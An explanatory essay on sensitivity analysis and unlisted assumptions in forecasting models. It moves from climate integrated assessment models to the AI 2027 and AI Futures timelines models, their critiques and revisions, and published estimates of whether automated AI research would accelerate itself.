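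### Explaining the gap between two scenarios

Climate researchers share a set of storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), about how the world might develop this century. SSP2 is the middle of the road, SSP1 is a richer and greener world, and SSP3 is poorer and more dependent on fossil fuels. Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues studied which assumptions cause emissions to differ between these pathways in *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2017). Their question is very similar to asking why two AI scenarios end differently.

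They sorted the assumptions into five groups: population, income per head, energy efficiency, fossil fuel supply and clean technology. Moving from SSP2 to SSP1, they first changed each group alone, then changed everything except that group. The first run gives the group's individual effect. The second gives the combined effect of the other four groups, and subtracting that from the whole gap between the scenarios gives the group's total effect, including interactions. The table for Stern and Nordhaus above works the same way, since starting with Nordhaus's values and changing one gives the same combination as starting with Stern's and changing the other two.

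The design needs few model runs. Each comparison takes five runs with one group changed, five with all but one changed, and one with everything changed. Two comparisons from a shared starting point need 23 runs, including the starting point itself. Six modelling teams ran all 23 twice, once without a climate policy and once with a price on carbon.

Without climate policy, cumulative emissions up to 2050 were 12 percent lower in SSP1 than in SSP2, averaged across the models. Better energy efficiency lowered them by 10 percent, higher income raised them by 5 percent, and population changed them by about 1 percent. Higher income would have raised emissions by 8 percent on its own, but extra income adds less to emissions when an economy uses energy efficiently.

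Large effects can cancel out. Between 2050 and 2090, emissions in SSP3 were only 10 percent higher than in SSP2. Lower income cut them by 44 percent, but poorer energy efficiency raised them by 24 percent and more plentiful fossil fuel by 17 percent. (These are medians across the models and include interactions, so they don't add up exactly.) Two scenarios with similar results can therefore rest on very different assumptions, and one piece of news may make their results diverge. AI forecasters who predict similar dates should compare their reasons as well.

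The ranking again reflects how much each assumption varies across the storylines. Population matters little up to 2050 partly because the storylines' population projections differ little by then. When Marangoni and colleagues adjusted for the size of each assumption's change, resources and technology became more important.

### Pindyck's objection

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that integrated assessment models are close to useless for policy analysis. The modeller can freely choose the discount rate, which greatly affects the results, and climate sensitivity is highly uncertain. He thought the worst problem was that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, because nobody has observed a modern economy at four or five degrees of warming. He also thought the models' precision gave a false impression of knowledge.

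Suppose two economists agree that 2.5 degrees of warming would cost 2 percent of output, but one assumes that damage rises with the square of temperature and the other with the cube. At 5 degrees their estimates are 8 and 16 percent, and at 7.5 degrees they are 18 and 54 percent. The two curves are hard to tell apart using data from a world that has warmed by less than 2 degrees.

The objection also affects sensitivity analysis, because its ranking of assumptions is only as good as the evidence for the ranges it tests. Many small uncertainties can also multiply into a huge one. *When All Models Are Wrong*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the Stern Review's estimates of lost output 200 years ahead as an example.

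Modellers admit that the models are crude. Nordhaus calls them a fuzzy telescope, and Weisbach, in his review of Nordhaus's book *The Climate Casino*, accepts that an unclear view of possible futures is better than none. Governments have to choose some climate policy, and those that choose without a model still make assumptions about damage and discounting but don't write them down. Pindyck proposed asking experts how likely a catastrophe is instead. That method is simpler and makes its basis clearer, but the experts must also rely on assumptions or models of their own.

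Both sides could accept using the models for the more modest purpose of finding where evidence is missing. Reed's, Anderson's and Gillingham's groups used different methods and all singled out the damage function, as did Pindyck without running a model. Sensitivity analysis was useful here because it showed that the weakest part of the model was also one of the most influential.

In 2024 Frances Moore and colleagues collected 1,823 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. They trained a statistical model to predict each estimate from the assumptions behind it, then used it to recalculate the estimates under the assumptions that surveyed experts found most credible. The average was $283 per ton of CO₂, and the middle 90 percent of values ran from $32 to $874. They attributed the high figure largely to differences in model structure, such as whether warming slows economic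 growth permanently or only lowers output for a year. The average in Gillingham and colleagues' study, where each model kept its structure, was about $13. The two figures use different discount rates and price levels, so structure explains only part of the gap.

New data introduced hidden assumptions. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz used regional economic records to estimate climate damage in the journal *Nature*, and found much larger losses than most earlier work. In August 2025 other researchers showed that faulty figures from one country, Uzbekistan, had greatly influenced the result. Leaving that country out reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent of output. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. The estimate had depended on Uzbek statistics being reliable, an assumption nobody would have put on a list,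 and the critics found it by dropping countries from the data one at a time.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate economists start with physics that almost everyone accepts. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, and all six models in Gillingham and colleagues' study assumed about 3 degrees of warming for a doubling of its concentration. But Calel and Stainforth's *On the Physics of Three Integrated Assessment Models* found that three influential models make different physical assumptions, which people comparing the models can easily mistake for economic disagreements. Calel and Stainforth could separate the two because physicists know what the climate part of a model should look like. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of how computation and research effort turn into ability. They disagree even about present-day uplift, as if climate economists disagreed about today's temperature.

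Climate modellers also share their inputs. Different teams use the same population and income pathways, so when their results differ, they can rule out those inputs as the cause. AI forecasters mostly choose their own inputs, and two published forecasts may differ in definitions, data and model structure at once.

Finally, climate modellers compare their models by running common scenarios, and the Stanford Energy Modeling Forum has brought teams together to do this for many years. AI has far fewer quantitative models, and they cover different things. Epoch AI's GATE, for instance, is called an "integrated assessment model" but is mainly about investment in AI and its effect on the economy, while the AI Futures Project models the automation of AI research.

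Within one model, however, AI forecasters could already copy the pathways study's method. If Kokotajlo and Lifland differed on ten inputs, 22 runs of their shared model would give the individual and total effect of each input: one run with each forecaster's full settings, ten with one input swapped, and ten with all but one swapped. Treating their judgement-based adjustments as an eleventh input would take two more runs. The 24 runs would show how much of the 26-month gap between their medians comes from the ten inputs and how much from the adjustments.

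## Finding assumptions that a model does not list

Sensitivity analysis can rank only the assumptions written into a model. AI forecasts leave things out, as DICE left out relative prices, and the AI Futures Project has documented an example from its own forecast in unusual detail. Between April and December 2025, its central date for superhuman coding moved almost five years later. Roughly three of those years came from changes to the model's structure, which nobody could have found by varying the model's inputs.

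### The AI 2027 timelines model

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the first model to support the claim in *AI 2027* that 2027 was a plausible year. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. (The Automated Coder, which later became the group's main milestone, is somewhat easier to reach.) The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's time horizon trend in four steps:

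1. Start from the time horizon in spring 2025, which was 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years of work and Jurkovic 1.5 months.
3. Calculate how long the time horizon takes to grow that far, and add a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough.
4. Shorten the result, because AI will help with AI research along the way.

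The third step needs a growth curve. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes equally long, so n doublings take n × T months, where T is the doubling time. If growth is superexponential, each doubling is faster than the last. The forecasters made each one 10 percent shorter, so n doublings take this many months:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Lifland gave the superexponential curve a 45 percent chance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model's successor, reports that with the other parameters at their medians, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 on that curve and 20 months later, in September 2028, on the exponential one. Readers could see the choice of curve, but they couldn't see how much it changed the importance of everything else in the model.

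### A curve that made other inputs irrelevant

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the pen name titotal, examines the equations and the code. The formula above cannot exceed T / 0.1, which is 45 months, however many doublings are needed. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by about January 2029, regardless of its starting value or the length a superhuman coder needs.

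The table shows the effect. It leaves out the few extra months in step 3 and all of step 4, and assumes 2,000 working hours per year. The 15-nanosecond starting value comes from a Reddit user's test of the model.

| Growth | Starting time horizon | Months to reach 1.5 months of work | Months to reach 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 minutes | 45 | 73 |
| Exponential | 15 nanoseconds | 206 | 234 |
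| Superexponential | 15 minutes | 29 | 37 |
| Superexponential | 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the required time horizon moves the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve and by 8 months on the superexponential curve. Starting from a time horizon 60 billion times lower delays the forecast by more than 13 years on the exponential curve and by at most 15 months on the superexponential one. When the Reddit user ran the full simulation, which mixes the curves, the median moved to 2035 but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026.

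An analyst who varied the inputs on the superexponential curve would have found, correctly, that the starting value and the required time horizon hardly mattered. That result follows from the choice of curve and doesn't show that the forecast is robust. The 45-month limit depends on the 10 percent figure, which was the same in every run, so the published spread of dates did not include any uncertainty about it. At 5 percent, the limit would have been 90 months. Lifland replaced the fixed figure with a range in a revision soon afterwards.

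In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo argued in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. A lower starting time horizon should therefore come with a longer starting doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right.

This is a good answer, and it means that the starting time horizon and the doubling time were never separate inputs. If the time horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling would take five months, and the superhuman coder would arrive five months later. If it were 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years. Without the adjustment, halving the time horizon would delay the superhuman coder by less than two months on Jurkovic's settings. An analyst who varied either input alone would have been testing a model that its makers didn't believe.

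### Reasons for the curve and its fit to the past

The forecasters had given four reasons for superexponential growth. titotal thought all of them weak:

- Companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this makes recent progress look faster than it really was, so it counts against the curve, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.
- Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to need fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because examples of short tasks are much more plentiful.
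- The time horizon had recently been doubling faster. That could also be a new, faster exponential trend or a temporary burst.
- An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The forecasters themselves had said they weren't sure that the argument applied under METR's definition.

In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their thinking had been underdeveloped, then put more weight on the curve than before. They now rely mainly on the last argument. They take the length of a task to mean the time a person needs to do it, so an AI that can do everything people can do has no upper limit on its time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite effective compute, the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. This argument doesn't establish when the faster growth starts, and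 the forecast date depends heavily on whether it starts at tasks of a few hours or several years.

Past data couldn't settle which curve to use either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. The six curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

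Running the model backwards was more productive because it exposed an error in step 4. The forecasters assumed that AI was speeding up research 1.1-fold in early 2025 and would speed it up 8.5-fold by the time of the superhuman coder. The code used geometric averaging to estimate the values in between, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, at the halfway point. When titotal extended the same formula into the past, it gave a speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

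Lifland had meant to average only the part that AI adds, the speed-up minus one. That gives a speed-up of √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or about 1.9, at the halfway point. The correction moved the median date nine months later. This and other corrections, many prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median across all simulated runs from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The group paid each critic $500.

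The corrected superexponential curve also fitted the older data much better, and the exponential one worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed much of this to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing. They also warned against relying on a trend that combines three different benchmarks.

The model's other version, which its makers preferred, had a different kind of hidden assumption. It started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Matching them meant scoring 1.5. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed that scores would level off at 2.0. They reported that this ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. More importantly, titotal found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve or its ceiling.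 Each forecaster had instead supplied the date by judgement. Lifland said that the fit had informed those judgements, and clarified the write-up.

### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the old model in December 2025, uses the time horizon for one purpose only, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The rest is a loop:

1. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and reaches 100 percent at the Automated Coder.
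2. Human and AI coding labour together determine how quickly a company can write the code for its experiments.
3. The experiments also need computing power. Coding labour can only partly make up for a shortage of it.
4. Research taste, the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, determines how much the company gains from each one.
5. The results make software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

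The last step contains the assumption that the group had missed. If S is the efficiency of the software and R is the amount of research effort, the new model uses this equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

β measures how much harder further gains become as software improves. Dividing both sides by S shows that efficiency grows at the rate R / S^β. If β is zero, doubling the research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. If β is above zero, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate at first, but the faster gains make later ones harder. When research effort is growing steadily and β is 1, a one-off doubling of effort eventually leaves software twice as efficient as it would have been and growing at the old rate.

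The old model had no β, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. The group wrote that it had not realised it was making this assumption. Nobody could have tested the assumption by changing the old model's parameters, because none of them represented β.

With median parameters, the new model gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, compared with January 2027 on the old model's superexponential curve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* splits the difference like this:

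| Change | Effect on the date | Could someone have found it by varying the old model's inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon growth | about 1 year later | Yes |
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the superhuman coder | about 2 years later | No |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | about 1 year later | Partly |
| Computing power for experiments limits progress | about 1 year later | No |

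The last column is a judgement based on the group's descriptions. The second row includes diminishing returns, the averaging error, and a separate decision to assume less help from AI in the years before the milestone. In the fourth row, the old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so extra programmers could never run short of computers for their experiments.

This kind of breakdown can depend on the order of the changes, as with the swaps between Stern's and Nordhaus's values. A shortage of computing power matters more if AI is adding a lot of labour, so some of the shift in the fourth row could be counted in the second. The total also depends on the starting point. The shift is three and a quarter years instead of five when measured from the old model's exponential curve. The group started from the superexponential curve because its new median parameters also imply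 superexponential growth.

The new structure is easier to defend, but its date isn't necessarily more accurate. If the group's November 2026 forecast is right and an even more capable system arrives in 2027, the old model's date of January 2027 was much closer than the corrected date of December 2031, partly because the old model's errors pushed its date earlier while progress turned out faster than most of the inputs implied. Finding a hidden assumption shows how much a forecast depends on it, but not whether the forecast was too early or too late.

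### What the new model still takes for granted

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, spent about an hour with members of the group and posted notes under the announcement. Kwa reported that the predicted arrival date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to how superexponential the growth of the time horizon is, and also sensitive to the present doubling time and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The rebuilt model therefore still relied on superexponential growth, the assumption at the centre of titotal's critique.

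Kokotajlo tested the choice of growth curve by switching to exponential growth and keeping his other settings. This delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030, so the choice of which years of data to trust offset four of the five years of delay.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the other settings should have stayed the same. In his view, exponential growth makes sense only if "time horizon" means something other than the longest task for which an AI beats a person, in which case the time horizon required for an Automated Coder would also change. A structural change can alter what a parameter means, so a forecaster who makes one should check whether the other parameters' values still make sense.

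Most items on Kwa's own list of things to investigate have no slider on the project's website. One was the value of AI-written code. According to Ryan Greenblatt, AI had written more than 70 percent of Anthropic's code by October 2025, but most of it was of low value. AI may be adding low-value extra work as well as replacing work that people used to do, and the model does not distinguish between the two. Kwa also wondered whether coding and research taste are separate skills or two ends of a range from small tasks to large ones.

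The August 2026 version also relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Its S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do would, if extended, level off above 100 percent. Lifland and colleagues chose this because a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would leave people always better at some important coding tasks, which they think is unrealistic. With that lower ceiling, the Automated Coder would never arrive.

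The assumption is reasonable over a long enough period, but the forecast depends on how long the last few tasks take. If AI does 95 percent of a programmer's work instantly and people must do the rest, the uplift is 20, the level that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder in the simple model. But a company that fired its programmers could not finish its projects. A reader of the August update raised the same objection, asking whether identifying an Automated Coder requires evidence that AI works independently, not just evidence of a speed-up.

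The full model includes a tail of difficult tasks, but when it is anchored to uplift, it calculates the length of that tail from the present uplift, the uplift's doubling time and the assumed S-shape. The climate damage curves had the same problem.

### Ways to look for what is missing

The group's history suggests that one way to find unlisted assumptions is to rebuild the model from different starting points. The old model treated AI's help with research as a multiplier that grew over time. In the new one, the modellers had to say where the help came from, which forced them to consider computing power for experiments and diminishing returns. Writing out each causal step is slow, but it replaces a vague multiplier with several claims that people can dispute separately.

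Replacing a single component takes less work. The August 2026 update changed several parts of the model, but it also let forecasters switch between three ways of setting the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, while leaving most of the loop alone:

- METR's time horizon, extended to the length that an Automated Coder would need.
- Coding uplift, where the present level and its doubling time determine the requirement.
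- The annual revenue of the leading AI developer, extended to the level at which the forecasters guess that an Automated Coder would exist.

For revenue, the forecasters used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and gave uplift the most weight.

The three methods gave similar dates, which suggests that the forecast depends less on the disputed time horizon curve than the December version did. If the dates had been years apart, the forecast would have depended heavily on the choice of method.

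Critics can think of tests that insiders don't. titotal fed the model absurd inputs, ran it backwards, fitted a rival curve with the same number of parameters, and searched the code for a component described in the text. All four tests exposed something. None required expertise in AI, and they take little time once the code is public. But titotal called the speed-up formula unjustified without mentioning diminishing returns. Critics tend to find faults in what a model contains, and are less likely than people who rebuild it to notice what it leaves out.

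The two sides still disagree about how much detail a model should include. titotal argues that a model with nine or more parameters and 11 data points can fit almost anything, and that each addition needs its own justification. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that they would have to adjust for an omitted factor by intuition anyway, and that others can criticise a number in a model more easily than an intuition. Both points are right, because a simple model is better for judging whether the data support a forecast, and a detailed one is better for finding out what the forecaster believes.

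Forecasters should also record the reason for every revision. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post, lists the group's past forecasts with explanations. Lifland's median forecast for when AI would match top experts at nearly all mental work moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Lifland attributed the July change to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The November change came from early results from the new model. At least half of the four-year delay came from modelling rather than news about AI.

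The record is thinner for earlier years. Lifland had forgotten exactly why his median fell from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, though he guessed that AI had progressed faster than expected. He thought a further move to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Hardly anyone records that kind of influence on a forecast at the time, though it is useful to know. One reader told the group that its disagreements with its earlier views were more interesting than the changes in its dates.

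A forecaster who revises a model can separate the effect of the new numbers from the effect of the new structure by running the old model with the new numbers and the new model with the old numbers. The first run shows how much the forecast would have changed if the structure had stayed the same. If the old model has no input for one of the new numbers, the forecaster has found an unlisted assumption.

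### Whether agreement between methods counts as evidence

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he was struck that the three methods in August gave nearly the same answer "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head. In the footnotes, however, the forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had already seen one set of results.

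Agreement reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the methods can be wrong in different ways. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of three methods has a typical error of 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is off by about 10.7 months, so the second and third methods add very little. (For three methods, the variance of the average is the variance of one method times c + (1 − c)/3, where c is the correlation.)

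The dates from the three methods are likely to be highly correlated. The methods share the whole loop, including its forecasts of computing power and staff, which Brendan Halstead noted the group had not updated since December. If those forecasts are wrong, all three dates shift in the same direction. The methods also share evidence, because the same few models from the same few companies have raised uplift, revenue and time horizons at once.

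Each method also contains a threshold that nobody has observed. If revenue grows by a factor of 5 to 7 each year, as the group estimates, a tenfold error in the revenue that corresponds to an Automated Coder shifts the forecast date by 14 to 17 months. In the simple uplift model with a five-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the speed that AI must add shifts the date by about 17 months. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 could easily, without meaning to, choose thresholds that give 2028.

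Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog gave reasons to distrust revenue in particular as a measure of AI progress. Competition could hold revenue down even as AI becomes more capable. Revenue could also keep rising without much progress, because some of it comes from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, but his overall median was 26 months from Lifland's, even though Lifland used the same methods. If the results depended mainly on evidence about the world, the two medians should have been closer. Part of the gap comes from Lifland's adjustment for unknown errors, but much of the rest probably reflects the values each person chose for quantities that nobody can measure.

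Kokotajlo also cited a fourth check, based on the group's estimate that events were moving at about 75 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Adjusting the scenario's timetable to that speed puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and adjusting it to 60 percent puts it in early 2028. This check uses real evidence about the pace of progress, but its assumption about how much progress is still needed comes from a scenario that the same people wrote.

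Models from other teams are a better test. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE estimate the computation that AGI needs by comparison with the human brain, and use no time horizons. When the AI Futures Project compared forecasts in December 2025, GATE gave 2034 with its median parameters. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but updating it for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms moved that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. These models are not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's model, because Davidson's inspired many of its choices. Comparing the three models won't reveal anything that they all leave out.

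## Assumptions with a threshold: whether AI research speeds itself up

Most assumptions move a forecast gradually. In the simple uplift model, a doubling time of six months instead of five delays an Automated Coder by about four months, and the story stays much the same. A few assumptions change how the model behaves once a parameter passes a critical value. The main example in AI forecasting is whether, after AI takes over AI research, each improvement takes less or more time than the last.

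In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones need more work. This added difficulty can outweigh the extra research that better AI supplies, even when AI does all the research.

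### The condition for acceleration

In the AI Futures Model, dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R, where S is software efficiency, R is research effort and β sets the diminishing returns. Once AI does the research, R depends on S. Suppose that R rises as S^m, so that doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^m. Substituting this gives

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × S^m = S^(1+m−β)

and dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential. If m is smaller, growth slows down, although software keeps improving.

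Doubling times make the effect easier to picture. Research effort doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). That increase in S changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m), so each doubling of research effort takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the total time for several doublings as a multiple of the time for the first.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
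|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 16 | 57 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 26 | 187 |

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at a ratio of 1.2. At 0.7, the total time approaches a limit of about 3.3 times the length of the first doubling, as with the superexponential curve for time horizons. Physical limits would eventually stop the process.

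Whether m exceeds β matters a great deal for a thousandfold increase in research effort, but rather little for an eightfold one. An eightfold increase is three doublings, which together take 2.7 times as long as the first one alone at a ratio of 0.9, and 3.3 times as long at 1.1. Early on, it is also hard to tell which side of the threshold the world is on. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.4 months at a ratio of 0.9 and 6.6 at 1.1, a difference of five weeks.

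### Where the models put themselves

Earlier takeoff models focused on the period before full automation of AI research. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model divided that research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Later work concentrated on what happens after full automation, where the threshold is central.

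The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 0.7. It assumed fixed computing power, and the forecasters crudely calculated the parameter for diminishing returns from their own estimate of how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next.

The December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave a very different answer. In its median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. Progress accelerates in 38 percent of the runs, and in 17 percent it accelerates at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*. The median figure comes from the formula 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which corresponds to a β of 0.315 and an m of 0.248. An m about a quarter larger would cross the threshold.

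These figures describe what happens if only research taste improves. The forecasters focus on taste because a shortage of computing power for experiments limits what extra coders can add. They combined three estimates: how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Most of the change since *AI 2027* comes from how quickly taste improves, which they estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

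This is thin evidence for a number that matters so much, and the model extrapolates it far beyond people. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is worth 3.7 times the median one. Extending that curve to nine standard deviations above the median makes an AI's research choices 50 times as valuable. Kwa, who reviewed the model, had no idea whether that was right.

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used the past rate of software improvement to estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, so r plays the same role as m/β. Their estimate from computer vision was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists this alongside other published estimates, including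 one from computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and two by Ho and Whitfill (2025). The table adds the AI Futures Project's two models and uses the formula above to convert between returns and doubling times.

| Estimate | Central return | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff model | about 2.1 | | 0.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
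| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, median | 0.79 | 38% of runs above 1 | 1.2 |

The rows measure slightly different things. The AI Futures Model row is about the quality of AI's research choices, while most of the others are about how much less computation a given result needs each year. Even so, the central estimates lie on both sides of 1, and nearly every range includes 1.

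### Two conditions at once

Using a single return also means implicitly assuming that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

The alternative model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Efficiency gains let the same computers do more work on the AI tasks, and capability gains let AI do tasks that previously needed people. Research accelerates only if both improve, because efficiency gains alone leave the human tasks as a bottleneck, and capability gains alone spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks.

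Each condition has its own return, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 in logarithms, or 2.5-fold) by that of research staff (0.86, or 2.4-fold), which gives 1.07. The return for capability is calculated from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, and the return is 3.45.

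With central values, both conditions hold and research accelerates. But in 200,000 random draws from the ranges, both held only 49 percent of the time. The median efficiency return was 1.07 and the median capability return was 2.01, but the median of the lower return in each draw was 0.99. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence.

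The draws are more useful for finding which assumption decides whether AI research accelerates. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45 percent of the variance in the yes-or-no result, and research staff growth for 11 percent. None of the other four inputs accounts for more than 2 percent. The six shares add up to 61 percent, and the rest comes from interactions between inputs, which thresholds tend to produce. Research accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

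The result also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli uses staff numbers, but the supply of AI chips has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research had depended on computing power instead of people, the same efficiency growth would mean a return of 0.77 instead of 1.07. With both as inputs, the return would fall between the two. The choice of input can therefore move the central estimate across the threshold.

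Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop is today, before AI has taken over the research. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent, for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which vary widely, so the true value could already be above 15 percent or well below 9 percent.

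AI research could also cross the threshold without staying above it. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency gains may accelerate for a while, but even if that process eventually needs no computation, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also point out that AI's progress could accelerate in optimising algorithms but not in work whose results are harder to check.

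### Whether scarce computing power holds research back

All the returns above could be too high if automated researchers have to wait for computing power. The dispute is about how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers add almost nothing once computing power runs short.

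Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the threshold for each case. If computers and researchers are substitutes, research effort keeps rising with the number of AI researchers, and the condition has the same form as before. If they are complements, a fixed stock of computers limits research effort. Then m falls to zero, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff would then be enough to cause an explosion.

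One estimate of σ uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing power and labor must be good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

Counting experiments instead of raw computation changed the estimate completely. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model, and models have grown so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without it. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour can't replace experiments at all.

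| | Raw computing power | Experiments near the size of the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 (about zero) |
| Labour and computing power | Substitutes | Complements |
| Condition for acceleration | Research effort grows faster than ideas get harder | Ideas get easier to find |

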